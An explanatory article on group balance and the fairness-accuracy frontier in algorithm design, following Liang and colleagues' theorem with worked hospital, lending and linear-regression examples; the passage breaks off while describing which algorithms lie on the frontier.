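# Group balance in a predictive algorithm's inputs and the trade-off between fairness and accuracy

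## What is being traded off when an algorithm is made fairer?

The information a predictive algorithm uses is group-balanced, roughly, when the rule that predicts best for each of two groups gives that group a lower error rate than the other. This property bears on an old argument about fairness, over whether it can ever make sense to accept worse predictions for both groups to make their error rates more similar.

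The economists Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) introduced the idea in *Algorithmic Design*. Computer scientists before them had mostly fixed a fairness requirement in advance and then searched for the best algorithm that met it, and a few had plotted the trade-off for particular data sets. Liang, Lu and Mu asked which features of the data shape the trade-off. Their paper went through several titles. Liang, Lu and Mu (2022), in *Algorithm Design*, still used the term "group-balance". Kyohei Okumura later joined as a fourth author, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published the article in May 2026. The abstract of Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Algorithm Design*, emphasizes the opposite property, "group skew". Inputs without group skew are group-balanced, so the substance is the same, but the word "balance" doesn't appear in the published abstract.

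Suppose a hospital uses an algorithm to decide which patients to treat, and the algorithm is right for 90% of patients in one group, Red, and 50% in the other, Blue. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy in Algorithm Design* gives an example that helps explain how such a difference can arise. A wealthy patient who has rarely seen a doctor has probably been healthy, but a poor patient with the same record may have stayed away because of the cost. The number of past visits therefore predicts need well for the wealthy patient and badly for the poor one.

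The hospital's managers might find a rule that does better for Blue patients and no worse for Red patients, and nobody would object to that. They might accept more mistakes about Red patients in return for fewer about Blue patients, which is an ordinary conflict of interest between two groups. Or they could toss a coin for every patient. A fair coin is right half the time for both groups, so the gap disappears, but Red loses 40 percentage points of accuracy and Blue gains nothing. Philosophers call this levelling down. Few people would defend the coin, but people do disagree about milder cases, in which both groups lose a little accuracy and the gap between them shrinks a lot.

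### Inputs, decisions and errors

In the model of Liang and colleagues, each person, such as a hospital patient, has three features. The inputs, X, are the information the algorithm may use, such as scans, blood tests and past hospital visits. The outcome, Y, is the fact that matters for the decision, such as whether the patient needs treatment, and is unknown when the decision is made. The group identity, G, is Red or Blue. An algorithm is a rule that assigns a decision, D, to each possible set of inputs, where 1 means treating the patient and 0 means not treating them. The same model applies to loan approvals, where the outcome is creditworthiness, and to bail and hiring decisions.

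The inputs may or may not include group identity, and other inputs can reveal it even when it is left out. Liang and colleagues cite Bertrand and Kamenica, who could identify people's gender almost perfectly from what they consumed. In the model, the two groups are given, and the designer, who chooses the algorithm, is assumed to know how inputs, outcomes and groups are related in the whole population.

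A loss function, ℓ, puts a number on how bad each decision is given the truth. In the simplest version a wrong decision costs 1 and a right one costs 0. A hospital could also count a missed illness as five times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. A group's error is its members' average loss. With r for Red's error and b for Blue's,

r = E[ℓ(D, Y) | G = Red] and b = E[ℓ(D, Y) | G = Blue],

where E[… | G = Red] stands for the average over Red people only. Under the simplest loss function these are just the shares of wrong decisions, so the hospital's algorithm has r = 10% and b = 50%. The loss need not be a mistake in the everyday sense, either. If a designer enters each patient's wellbeing with a minus sign, "error" measures how badly off a group is, and the mathematics stays the same.

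Accuracy improves when both groups' error rates fall, and fairness improves when the gap between them, |r − b|, narrows. Fairness here means similar error rates, which is only one of several definitions and a narrow one. Liang and colleagues concede that a perfect prediction of who will commit a crime would count as perfectly fair on this measure, even if historical injustice lay behind the two groups' different crime rates. They also cite Kasy and Abebe's warning that an algorithm can be fair within one decision and still deepen inequality in the wider society.

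### The feasible set

Each algorithm produces a pair of errors (r, b), which is a point in a plane with Red's error on the horizontal axis and Blue's on the vertical axis. More accurate predictions lie towards the bottom left. The two groups have equal errors along the 45-degree line through the origin. Blue is worse off above this line, and Red is worse off below it. The feasible set is every point that some algorithm can reach with the inputs it has.

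This set is convex, meaning that whenever two points are feasible, so is every point on the line segment between them. This is because a designer may mix algorithms at random. Suppose the hospital tosses a coin for each patient to choose between its current algorithm, with errors (10%, 50%), and a purely random decision, with errors (50%, 50%). Red's error is then halfway between 10% and 50%, at 30%, while Blue's stays at 50%. The new point, (30%, 50%), is the midpoint of the segment between the two old ones, and the hospital could reach any other point on that segment by changing the odds. This works because a group's error is an average loss, and the average loss under a mixture of algorithms is the same mixture of their average losses.

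The feasible set also has straight edges. Three yes-or-no inputs make eight possible patient profiles, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign a yes or a no to each profile. These 256 rules give at most 256 points, and mixing the rules produces every point between them. Liang and colleagues prove that the feasible set is a closed convex polygon whenever the inputs can take only finitely many values. The set is still convex if the designer may use only simple rules, such as linear ones, as long as mixing those rules is allowed.

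The following example uses made-up numbers. The hospital's current algorithm is rule A, the two groups are equally large, and the lower left edge of the feasible set runs through four corners, A to D.

| Rule | Red's error | Blue's error | Average error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 30% | 40 points |
| B | 14% | 40% | 27% | 26 points |
| C | 30% | 36% | 33% | 6 points |
| D | 37% | 37% | 37% | 0 points |
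| Coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

A is the Red-optimal point because no feasible rule has a lower Red error, and C is likewise the Blue-optimal point. If several points tie for the lowest error in one group, the optimal point is the one with the lowest error for the other group. D is the fairness-optimal point because it has no gap between the groups' errors and makes fewer errors than the coin, which also has no gap. The hospital might arrive at D by discarding a test result that helps predict both groups' needs but helps far more with Red.

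### Two kinds of dominance

Economists use Pareto dominance to compare outcomes without weighing one person's interests against another's. One pair of errors Pareto-dominates another if it has a lower error for at least one group and a higher error for neither. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible pairs that no other feasible pair Pareto-dominates. In the example, the frontier runs from A through B to C, and along it one group's error can fall only if the other's rises. D is not on the frontier because C has lower errors for both groups.

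Somebody who cares about the gap could reject that verdict on D. Liang and colleagues therefore use a more demanding relation, fairness-accuracy dominance. A pair (r, b) dominates a pair (r′, b′) in this sense if

r ≤ r′, b ≤ b′ and |r − b| ≤ |r′ − b′|,

with at least one of the three inequalities strict. (In the 2021 version the three economists called this relation, too, Pareto dominance, which can confuse anyone who reads the versions side by side.) The third condition does a good deal of work. Suppose Blue has the higher error. A change that helps both groups then counts as an improvement only if Blue's error falls by at least as many points as Red's, and not by so much that an even wider gap opens on the other side. A move from the coin to D passes, since both errors fall by 13 points and the gap stays at zero. A move from D to C fails. Red gains seven points and Blue only one, so a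 gap of six points opens where there was none.

The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the feasible pairs that no other feasible pair dominates in this second sense. It always contains the whole Pareto frontier. If one pair fairness-accuracy dominates another, neither of its errors is higher, and at least one must be lower, because the gap cannot change while both errors stay the same. The first pair therefore also Pareto-dominates the second, so a pair that is not Pareto-dominated cannot be fairness-accuracy dominated either. The fairness-accuracy frontier can be longer than the Pareto frontier, as it is in the hospital example, where it runs from A through B and C to D. From C to D, both groups' errors rise while the gap closes.

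### What different designers would choose

The frontier is meant for people with very different views of fairness. Liang and colleagues allow any ranking of error pairs that agrees with fairness-accuracy dominance whenever one pair dominates the other. Several familiar positions meet this condition, and they leave open which ranking is right.

A utilitarian designer minimises the average error in the whole population. In the hospital, that means choosing rule B, which has an average error of 27%. Each group counts in proportion to its size. If Blue patients made up only a tenth of the total, the average error would be 14% under A and 16.6% under B, and the utilitarian would stay with A, even though it misjudges half of all Blue patients. A designer can correct for this by weighting the groups differently.

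A Rawlsian designer, named after the philosopher John Rawls, wants only to minimise the error of the group with the higher error. This designer chooses C, where that group's error is 36%, and has no reason to move to D, which would close the gap but raise Blue's error by a point. An egalitarian designer, as the model defines the term, minimises the gap first and uses the average error only to break ties. This designer chooses D over both C and the coin.

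Much of the computer science literature instead caps the gap at some number c and minimises the average error within the cap. (The designer judges any pair that breaks the cap as an egalitarian would.) With c at 10 points, the best choice is a mixture that applies rule B to one patient in five and rule C to the rest. Its errors are 26.8% for Red and 36.8% for Blue, exactly 10 points apart, and the average is 31.8%, a little better than under C alone. With c at zero, the best choice is D. Liang and colleagues also include a proposal by Viviano and Bradic to put accuracy first by ruling out every Pareto-dominated option and then picking the one with the smallest gap from those that remain. In the hospital, that option is C.

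A designer can give each group's error a positive weight, give the gap between the errors a weight of zero or more, and choose the algorithm that minimises the weighted sum. Liang and colleagues prove that varying the weights traces out the entire fairness-accuracy frontier and nothing else. In the hospital example, if both errors have a weight of 1, the designer chooses B when the gap's weight is below 0.6, C when it is between 0.6 and about 1.33, and D when it is higher. Moving from C to D adds eight points of error (seven for Red and one for Blue) and reduces the gap by six points, so it lowers the weighted sum only when the gap's weight exceeds 8/6, or about 1.33.

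No point can be removed from the frontier without taking away someone's possible first choice. Liang and colleagues show this by constructing an artificial ranking for each point, under which that point is the only best feasible choice. The ranking puts the point at the top, together with every pair that would dominate it, and orders all other pairs by total error. Since no feasible pair dominates the point, it is the only feasible pair at the top.

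Laboratory evidence suggests that some people would choose D over C. In *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2007), subjects divided payoffs between themselves and others. Liang and colleagues report that 31% of the subjects in an experiment from that paper chose allocations that were more equal but Pareto-dominated.

That figure probably should not carry much weight. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Pareto Damaging Behaviors*, tested for such choices in an experiment. They asked 58 people at Berkeley to make 50 decisions each about allocating tokens to themselves and an anonymous other person. The menus were step-shaped, with only two efficient options, so a subject who wanted a more equal result generally had to waste tokens. The researchers set aside five subjects who often wasted tokens on both sides at once. Among the remaining 53, 28.9% of choices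 left at least one person with less than they could have had without reducing the other's share. Many of these choices had nothing to do with equality, since 424 of the 513 that hurt only the other person increased inequality. Ten of the 53 subjects (about 19%) gave up some of their own money to make the result more equal.

The subjects also had their own money at stake, whereas a hospital manager who sets error rates for two groups of patients is a third party, so the comparison is loose. Charness and Rabin (2001) found in a range of simple games that people cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest, than about reducing differences. So designers who would pick D are most likely a minority. The theory requires only that some such designers exist, because a frontier that stopped at C would leave out the option they like best.

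## When are an algorithm's inputs group-balanced?

Whether an algorithm's inputs are group-balanced depends only on which group has the lower error at two points of the feasible set, the Red-optimal point and the Blue-optimal point. In the hospital example, Red has the lower error under its own best rule, A (10% against 50%), and also under Blue's best rule, C (30% against 36%), so the inputs are skewed towards Red. If Red's error under C had been 40%, each group would have had the lower error under its own best rule, and the inputs would have been balanced.

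Liang and colleagues loosely describe inputs as balanced when accurate predictions for one group can be separated from accurate predictions for the other. With skewed inputs they can't be separated, so the hospital can't predict as well as possible for Blue without predicting at least as well for Red.

### The exact definition

Liang and colleagues define skew and call everything else balanced. Inputs are skewed towards Red if

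r < b at the Red-optimal point and r ≤ b at the Blue-optimal point.

An algorithm's inputs are skewed towards Blue if b < r at the Blue-optimal point and b ≤ r at the Red-optimal point. Inputs that are skewed towards neither group are group-balanced.

Only two cases remain. In the first, which Liang and colleagues call strict group balance, each group has a strictly lower error than the other at its own optimal point. In the second, both optimal points lie on the 45-degree line. They must then be the same point, because if they were different, one would have lower errors for both groups and the other could not be optimal for either.

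A little algebra rules out the remaining combinations. Suppose the Red-optimal point is on the 45-degree line, with both errors equal to x, and the Blue-optimal point is somewhere else. Blue's error at its own optimal point is at most x, and Red's error is at least x everywhere. Because the two points differ, Blue's error is strictly lower than Red's at the Blue-optimal point, so the inputs are skewed towards Blue. It is also impossible for each group to do worse than the other at its own optimal point, because each group's lowest possible error would then be higher than the other's.

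Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, state the definition geometrically. Inputs are balanced if the two optimal points both lie on the 45-degree line or lie strictly on opposite sides of it. In the second case, the inputs are strictly balanced.

If the Red-optimal point lies above the line and the Blue-optimal point lies exactly on it, Liang and colleagues define the inputs as skewed towards Red by convention. This choice matters little because the Blue-optimal point is then also the fairness-optimal point.

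### A test with one comparison

The definition mentions four errors, but one comparison settles the matter. Write m_R and m_B for the lowest errors that any available algorithm can achieve for Red and for Blue, and suppose that Red's is lower. At the Red-optimal point, Red's error is m_R and Blue's is at least m_B, so Red is bound to do better there. That leaves the Blue-optimal point. Blue's error there is m_B, and Red's is m_R + c, where c is the extra error that Red suffers when the hospital uses Blue's best algorithm instead of Red's. (If several algorithms are equally good for Blue, c refers to the one that is best for Red.) Red does at least as well as Blue at this point whenever m_R + c ≤ m_B. The inputs are therefore

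- skewed towards Red if m_B − m_R ≥ c, and
- strictly balanced if m_B − m_R < c.

In the hospital example, the lowest error is 10% for Red and 36% for Blue, a difference of 26 points. Under Blue's best rule, Red's error rises by 20 points, from 10% to 30%. The inputs are skewed because this increase is smaller than the 26-point difference.

The difference m_B − m_R measures how much harder Blue is to predict than Red, even with an algorithm chosen for Blue alone. The extra error c measures how far the two groups need different algorithms, but it counts only the harm to Red, the group that is easier to predict. The harm to Blue from using Red's best algorithm doesn't affect the classification. Liang and colleagues use the same shortcut when they test hospital data for skew by checking a single inequality.

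The test assumes that one group's lowest error is below the other's. If the two are equal, the inputs are always balanced. When a single algorithm achieves both minimums, the groups' optimal points coincide on the 45-degree line. Otherwise, at each group's optimal point, the other group has the higher error.

### Two examples to keep in view

In each of the following two examples, the hospital sees one input with three possible values, and each value is equally common in both groups. All mistakes count equally. The table gives the chance that a patient with each value needs treatment.

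| Example and group | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Red | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A, Blue | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B, Red | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| B, Blue | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A group's best rule treats patients with a given value if more than half of the group's patients with that value need treatment. In example A, the best rule for Red treats value 1 only. It is wrong for 10% of Red patients with value 1, 30% with value 2 and 20% with value 3, so Red's error is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2)/3 = 0.200. The same rule gives Blue an error of (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3 = 0.633. The best rule for Blue treats value 2 only and gives errors of 0.600 for Red and 0.167 for Blue. The optimal points are (0.200, 0.633) for Red and (0.600, 0.167) for Blue, with Red's error first. Each group has a much lower error than the other at its own optimal point, so the inputs are strictly balanced.

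In example B, the best rule for Red again treats only value 1, giving errors of (0.200, 0.467). The best rule for Blue treats values 1 and 3, giving errors of (0.233, 0.333). Red has the lower error under both rules, so the inputs are skewed towards Red.

| Example | Difference between lowest errors | Group with the lower one | Its extra error under the other group's best rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
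| A | 0.033 | Blue | 0.467 | Balanced |
| B | 0.133 | Red | 0.033 | Skewed towards Red |

The best decision for value 3 differs between the two groups in example B, so a difference isn't enough for balance. The wrong decision must also add enough error for the group that is easier to predict. If a share p of a group's patients with some value need treatment, the wrong decision for that value is incorrect for an additional share |2p − 1| of them compared with the right one. The extra error c is the sum of these shares over the values where the groups' best decisions differ, weighted by how common each value is. In example B, value 3 is the only such value, and p = 0.45 for Red. The two decisions are almost equally accurate for those patients, so c is only 0.1/3, or 0.033.

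The inputs would change from skewed to balanced if only 10% of Red patients with value 3 needed treatment, instead of 45%. Red would be even easier to predict, with a lowest error of 0.083, and the difference between the groups' lowest errors would grow from 0.133 to 0.250. But Blue's best rule would still treat everybody with value 3, which would now be a mistake for 90% of the Red patients with that value. Red's extra error under that rule would rise to 0.267, more than the 0.250 difference. The classification changes at 15%, where both groups have an error of one third at the Blue-optimal point.

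The classification also depends on the loss function. If the data in example B stay as in the table but an unnecessary treatment carries a loss of 2 and a missed illness a loss of 1, as might be reasonable for a dangerous operation, a rule should treat only patients whose probability of needing treatment is above two thirds. Red's best rule still treats value 1 only, but Blue's best rule now treats value 3 only. The average losses are (0.217, 0.600) at the Red-optimal point and (0.717, 0.500) at the Blue-optimal point, so the inputs are balanced. Calling a data set "balanced" or "skewed" is therefore shorthand, because the classification also depends on the outcome, the pair of groups, the loss function and the set of permitted algorithms.

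### What balance should not be confused with

In machine learning, a "balanced" data set usually means one with similar numbers of examples from each class or group. Group balance has nothing to do with such numbers. A hospital that collected 10,000 records from each group in example B would have a balanced data set in the ordinary sense, and its inputs would still be skewed. In example A, a hospital with 9,900 Red records and 100 Blue ones would have balanced inputs. The definition refers to the whole population, and each group's error is an average over its own members, so the groups' sizes drop out as well. (Sample size does affect how well the hospital can find the best rules, which is a separate problem.)

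Base rates, the shares of each group with a positive outcome, don't determine whether the inputs are balanced either. Suppose half of each group needs treatment, and a scan is right for 95% of Red patients and 70% of Blue patients, whether or not they are ill. Following the scan is the best rule for both groups, so both optimal points are (5%, 30%) and the inputs are skewed despite equal base rates. If instead 80% of Red patients and 20% of Blue patients need treatment and the scan is never wrong, both optimal points are (0%, 0%) and the inputs are balanced.

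Base rates are central to a related debate, which may explain part of the confusion. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) derives a relationship between common measures of fairness, baseline differences between groups and a model's accuracy. It holds for models calibrated over the population as a whole, meaning that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk have the outcome. For these models, a fairness intervention that leaves accuracy unchanged can only exchange one form of unfairness for another. That result describes how several fairness measures constrain one another for a given model, whereas balance concerns a single measure, the gap in average loss, across all the algorithms that the inputs allow.

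An algorithm's error rates don't show whether its inputs are group-balanced, though equal error rates are perhaps the easiest thing to mistake for balance. Auditors often compare a model's performance across subgroups such as races or genders. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) examines this practice, known as disaggregated evaluation. Such an audit measures only one point in the feasible set. If a hospital tossed a coin instead of using the scan that is right for 95% of Red and 70% of Blue patients, an auditor would find an error rate of 50% in both groups, but the inputs would still be skewed. In example A, an auditor who examined Red's best rule would find error rates of 20% and 63%, even though the inputs are balanced. To learn whether inputs are balanced, an auditor needs to know how both groups would fare under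 two particular algorithms, and the hospital may be using neither of them.

### Linear models

The same test gives a simple formula for one of the most common kinds of prediction. Suppose the decision is now a predicted number, such as a patient's future medical costs, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. For members of Red, the outcome follows

Y = X·β_R + ε,

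where X·β_R is a weighted sum of the inputs, the coefficients β_R are the weights, and ε is noise that averages zero whatever the inputs are. Write σ_R² for the variance of the noise. Blue has its own coefficients β_B and its own noise variance σ_B². The designer has to use one set of coefficients, β, for everybody.

A Red member's outcome then misses the prediction by ε + X·(β_R − β). Squaring this and averaging over Red gives

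Red's error = σ_R² + E[(X·(β − β_R))² | G = Red].

The cross term disappears because the noise averages zero at every value of the inputs. Red's lowest error is therefore σ_R², which the designer reaches by using Red's own coefficients. If Red has the lower noise variance, the extra error that Red suffers under Blue's coefficients is

c_R = E[(X·(β_B − β_R))² | G = Red],

and the inputs are strictly balanced exactly when σ_B² − σ_R² < c_R. In words, the difference in noise has to be smaller than the cost to the less noisy group of using the other group's coefficients.

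Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, reach nearly the same condition. The October 2026 revision of their paper shows that a linear model is balanced if

σ_R² − σ_B² ≤ c_B and σ_B² − σ_R² ≤ c_R,

where c_B is the cost to Blue of using Red's coefficients, averaged over Blue's inputs. One of these inequalities always holds, because its left side is zero or negative while its right side can't be negative. The other is the condition derived above, except that Fallah and colleagues allow equality. Where the noisier group's optimal point lies exactly on the 45-degree line and the other group's does not, they count the inputs as balanced, and Liang and colleagues count them as skewed. The two conditions agree everywhere else. Fallah and colleagues state theirs only as sufficient for balance, but the derivation shows that it is also necessary, apart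 from that tie.

For example, take a single input whose square averages 1 in both groups. Let its coefficient be 2 for Red and 3 for Blue, and let the noise variances be 1 and 1.5. Using Blue's coefficient raises Red's error by (3 − 2)² × 1 = 1, which is more than the 0.5 difference in noise variance. The optimal points are (1, 2.5) for Red and (2, 1.5) for Blue, so the inputs are balanced. Now suppose the input varies less among Red people, and its square averages only 0.4 for them. Using Blue's coefficient then raises Red's error by only 0.4, so at the Blue-optimal point Red's error is 1.4 and Blue's is 1.5. The inputs are now skewed, although the coefficients and noise variances are the same.

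This formula also helps with a case that Liang and colleagues mention, in which inputs have the same implications for both groups but the measurements are more accurate for one. Their example is medical data that doctors record more carefully for high-income patients. Poor measurement has two opposing effects. It makes outcomes look noisier, which makes skew more likely, but it also weakens the relationship between the recorded input and the outcome. The groups' best coefficients therefore differ, which makes balance more likely.

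In a simple version, the inputs are always skewed. Suppose that the outcome is a patient's true health score plus some noise of variance 0.2, and that the true score has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. The hospital records the score exactly for Red but adds an independent measurement error for Blue, also with mean 0 and variance 1. The best coefficient on the recorded score is 1 for Red but only 0.5 for Blue, because half of the variation in Blue's recorded scores is measurement error. The lowest possible error is 0.2 for Red and 0.7 for Blue, a difference of 0.5. Using Blue's coefficient for Red raises Red's error by only (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, so the inputs are skewed because Red's error is still lower than Blue's.

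If measurement error makes up a share s of the variation in Blue's recorded scores, the difference in lowest errors is s and Red's extra error is s². The difference is therefore larger than the extra error whenever s is between 0 and 1. This assumes that the true score is equally spread out in both groups and relates to the outcome in the same way.

Real applications can mix the two influences. In lending, Fallah and colleagues note, the relationship between applicants' characteristics and default can differ across groups. They attribute this partly to credit scores being a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups, as Blattner and Nelson found. Noisier scores alone would suggest skewed inputs, but the inputs could still be balanced if other characteristics also had different implications for the two groups. The designer would have to estimate both quantities.

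### Four cases that theory can settle

In the 2024 version of their paper, Liang and colleagues work through four cases in which assumptions about the population are enough to classify the inputs. In each case, the classification depends on the sizes of the two quantities in the test, the difference between the groups' lowest errors and the extra error c.

The simplest case is full independence, where group identity is unrelated to the inputs and outcomes taken together. Red and Blue are then like two random samples from the same population. Every algorithm has the same error for both groups, so the whole feasible set lies on the 45-degree line and the two optimal points coincide. The inputs are group-balanced, but not strictly.

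Suppose instead that the inputs relate to the outcome differently in the two groups, but the noise around each relationship is the same. With squared loss, both groups then have the same lowest error, the variance of the noise. Using the other group's relationship cannot reduce a group's error below this, so the inputs must be balanced. The balance is strict if the designer may use any function of the inputs and the two relationships differ for inputs that occur in both groups. Fallah and colleagues note that the inputs are always balanced in one example of this setting, a linear model with equal noise variances.

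The inputs are instead skewed towards Red when both groups share one relationship but the noise is larger for Blue. The same algorithm is then best for everybody, so c is zero, while the difference between the lowest errors is positive. Liang and colleagues cite Rothstein's finding that SAT scores predict college grades better for high-income students than for low-income ones. This would produce skew if a given score implied the same expected grades in both groups, but the finding alone doesn't establish that.

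In the last case, group identity adds nothing to the prediction once the designer knows the inputs. Liang and colleagues mention a possible example, data in which Ludwig and Mullainathan found that race did not help predict criminal risk after accounting for arrest. In this case, a Red and a Blue person with the same inputs have the same chance of each outcome, so the same decision is best for both. If the designer may use any algorithm, one algorithm is best for both groups and c is again zero. The inputs are skewed unless that algorithm has equal errors for the two groups.

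This can happen even though the outcome is no noisier for a Blue person than for a Red person with the same inputs. Suppose that in both groups, 90% of patients with a shadow on a scan need treatment, as do 40% of those without one. The best rule is to treat only the patients with a shadow, which is wrong for 10% of patients with a shadow and 40% of those without. If 80% of Red patients and 20% of Blue patients have a shadow, the error rate is 16% for Red and 34% for Blue. Red's rate is lower because more Red patients have a shadow, and the rule is wrong less often for those patients.

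The condition that any algorithm is allowed matters. Suppose an illness is common under age 30 and over 70, equally in both groups, but Red patients are mostly young and Blue patients mostly old. If the hospital can use only a single age cut-off, the best rule for Red treats patients under 30, and the best rule for Blue treats patients over 70. When the two groups' age distributions mirror each other, each group does better under its own rule and the inputs are balanced. An unrestricted algorithm would treat both the young and the old, which would remove the conflict between the groups.

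Group identity also adds nothing to a prediction if it is already among the inputs. An unrestricted algorithm can then apply Red's best rule to Red and Blue's best rule to Blue, so c is zero, and the inputs are skewed whenever the two groups' lowest errors differ. Adding group identity to example A would move both optimal points to (0.200, 0.167). Blue would have the lower error there, so the inputs would change from strictly balanced to skewed towards Blue, even though each group's lowest possible error would stay the same.

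## Why does group balance decide the shape of the frontier?

In the hospital example, the fairness-accuracy frontier continues past the Pareto frontier, from C to D, and the inputs are skewed towards Red. These two facts are connected. According to the main theorem of Liang and colleagues,

- if the inputs are group-balanced, the fairness-accuracy frontier is exactly the Pareto frontier, and
- if the inputs are skewed towards one group, the frontier is the lower boundary of the feasible set from that group's optimal point to the fairness-optimal point. It includes the whole Pareto frontier.

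When the inputs are skewed towards Red, the fairness-accuracy frontier extends beyond the Pareto frontier, starting at the Blue-optimal point. Along this extension, Red's error rises, Blue's error usually rises too, and the gap between them shrinks. Blue's error can stay level for a while if the changed decisions affect only Red's error, which may happen when the inputs reveal who belongs to Red. With balanced inputs there is no such extension, so an egalitarian and a utilitarian choose from the same options however much they disagree about the gap.

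### The proof

The proof eliminates points of the feasible set until only the frontier remains. It requires only that the set be convex and closed, so the theorem also holds when designers are limited to mixtures of simple rules.

At any point in the interior of the feasible set, the designer can lower both errors by the same small amount δ without leaving the set. Both groups gain, and the gap stays the same because (b − δ) − (r − δ) = b − r. The new point dominates the old one, so no interior point is on the frontier. (This step assumes that accuracy and fairness are about the same errors. If the designer measures them with two different loss functions, the theorem fails as it stands.)

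The same diagonal move eliminates much of the boundary. It is impossible only on the part that faces the bottom left, which runs from the point where b − r is largest to the point where it is smallest. From its upper end, this part goes down and to the left as far as the Red-optimal point, then down and to the right along the Pareto frontier to the Blue-optimal point, and finally up and to the right. The stretch before the Pareto frontier can be called the left arm and the stretch after it the right arm, though either may be missing. (If the whole feasible set is a line segment, the details differ slightly but the result is the same.)

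Suppose that Red has the lower error at the Red-optimal point, as it does when the inputs are strictly balanced or skewed towards Red. On the left arm, Blue's error exceeds Red's by at least as much as it does at that point. Every point on the arm except the Red-optimal point at its end has feasible points directly below it, so the designer can lower Blue's error a little without changing Red's. This also shrinks the gap between their errors, so none of those other points is on the frontier.

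If the inputs are strictly balanced, a similar move eliminates the right arm. Red has the higher error at the Blue-optimal point and everywhere on the right arm, so the designer can shrink the gap by lowering Red's error alone. Only the Pareto frontier remains, and no feasible point dominates any point on it. This proves the first part of the theorem for strict balance. If both optimal points coincide on the 45-degree line, the same two moves eliminate everything except that point.

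If the inputs are skewed towards Red, Blue still has the higher error at the start of the right arm. Lowering Red's error alone would now widen the gap, so this move no longer eliminates anything. To see that no other move does either, take any point between the Blue-optimal point and the fairness-optimal point. The boundary has some slope s there, which is at least 0 and less than 1, so Blue's error rises by s points for every point added to Red's. Because the feasible set is convex, all of it lies on or above the straight line that extends this piece of the boundary. An alternative that lowers Red's error by x can therefore lower Blue's by at most s·x, and the gap widens by at least

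x − s·x = (1 − s)·x.

This is positive unless x is zero, and if x is zero, Blue's error can't fall. No feasible point dominates the starting point, so the whole stretch up to the fairness-optimal point is on the frontier.

In the hospital example, s is 1/7 between C and D, which is why a move back from D to C reopens the gap.

The frontier ends at the fairness-optimal point for one of two reasons. If the right arm crosses the 45-degree line, Red has the higher error beyond the crossing, so lowering Red's error alone is again an improvement. If the right arm stops short of the line, the gap is smallest at the arm's end, and there are no points beyond it.

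The 45-degree line matters because every step along the right arm harms Red more than Blue. If Red is better off than Blue at the Blue-optimal point, such a step narrows the gap, and someone who cares enough about the gap may accept it. If Red is worse off there, the step widens the gap and harms Red, so nobody has a reason to take it.

A lending example in Kyohei Okumura's slides on the 2021 paper by Liang and colleagues shows how group balance can arise. Frequent moves between homes might signal high creditworthiness among high-income applicants and low creditworthiness among low-income ones. When an applicant has moved often, a lender who doesn't know the applicant's income must choose which group to judge more accurately. If enough accuracy depends on choices like this, the lender can change which group has the higher error while staying on the Pareto frontier. The groups' errors are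 equal at some point on that frontier, and that point is best even for a lender who cares only about the gap between them.

### Policies that make predictions worse for both groups

Liang and colleagues draw a corollary about policies that accept more errors for both groups in order to narrow the gap between them. Suppose the fairness-optimal point differs from both group-optimal points. Then the inputs are skewed if and only if the frontier contains two points, one of which Pareto-dominates the other but has a larger gap.

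Designers can end up at a Pareto-dominated point by ignoring information. Liang and colleagues note that some medical practitioners recommend removing race from clinical prediction algorithms while acknowledging that it helps predict outcomes for both groups. Some universities have stopped considering test scores, even though the scores help predict college grades in all the relevant groups. If the inputs are skewed, people may disagree about such a policy simply because they differ in how much they care about the gap, but if the inputs are balanced, no amount of concern about the gap can justify a Pareto-dominated outcome.

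This is because some other algorithm with the same inputs has no higher error for either group and no larger gap, and improves on at least one of these three measures. For example, suppose the hospital in example A treats patients with values 1 and 2, so its errors are 0.333 for Red and 0.367 for Blue. A manager who wants equal errors proposes a coin toss, which closes the gap but raises both errors to 0.5. The hospital could instead close the gap by turning away one in 14 of its patients with value 1, chosen at random, which would make both errors only 0.352.

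The better alternative still raises Red's error from 0.333 to 0.352, and Red patients may object. Balance guarantees only that the dispute is between the two groups, and that nobody needs to make both groups worse off to narrow the gap in error rates. The argument also assumes that the hospital can adopt the better algorithm, and it leaves aside reasons for a policy other than error rates, such as patients' trust in their doctors.

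The condition about the fairness-optimal point is necessary because inputs can be skewed even when no algorithm can shrink the gap. Suppose the hospital predicts medical costs with squared loss. The inputs have the same distribution in both groups and the same relationship to costs, but the variance of the noise is 1 for Red and 1.5 for Blue. Every algorithm then gives Blue an error 0.5 higher than Red's. The inputs are skewed towards Red, but worse predictions can't narrow the gap, so the frontier is a single point.

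The published abstract of Liang and colleagues leaves out this exception. It describes reducing accuracy for both groups to increase fairness as justified "if and only if inputs are group skewed". Okumura's slides on the 2021 version make a weaker claim, that such a reduction can be optimal only when the inputs are skewed, and this holds without exception. ("Justified" here means that some ranking consistent with fairness-accuracy dominance favours the reduction, which is different from saying that it is morally right.)

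The exception is much narrower for yes-or-no outcomes, as long as only wrong decisions carry a loss and the hospital may treat everybody or nobody. Treating everybody gives the group with the greater need for treatment the lower error, because fewer of its members receive treatment they don't need, while treating nobody gives that group the higher error. Some mixture of the two policies gives both groups the same error, so the fairness-optimal point always has a gap of zero. (If both groups have the same need, either policy alone does this.) With inputs skewed towards Red, the exception arises only when the Blue-optimal point lies exactly on the 45-degree line.

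The corollary also gives designers a reason to look for better data. Liang and colleagues point out that if new inputs made a skewed set balanced, a designer would no longer need to consider Pareto-dominated outcomes to improve fairness.

### Which algorithms lie on the frontier?

If the designer may use any function of the inputs, Liang and colleagues can also describe the algorithms that produce the frontier. The construction starts from Red's best rule and switches the decision for one input value at a time. For each value x, let

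- Δ_R(x) be the change in Red's error when the decision at x switches away from the one that is best for Red, and
- Δ_B(x) be the change in Blue's error from the same switch.

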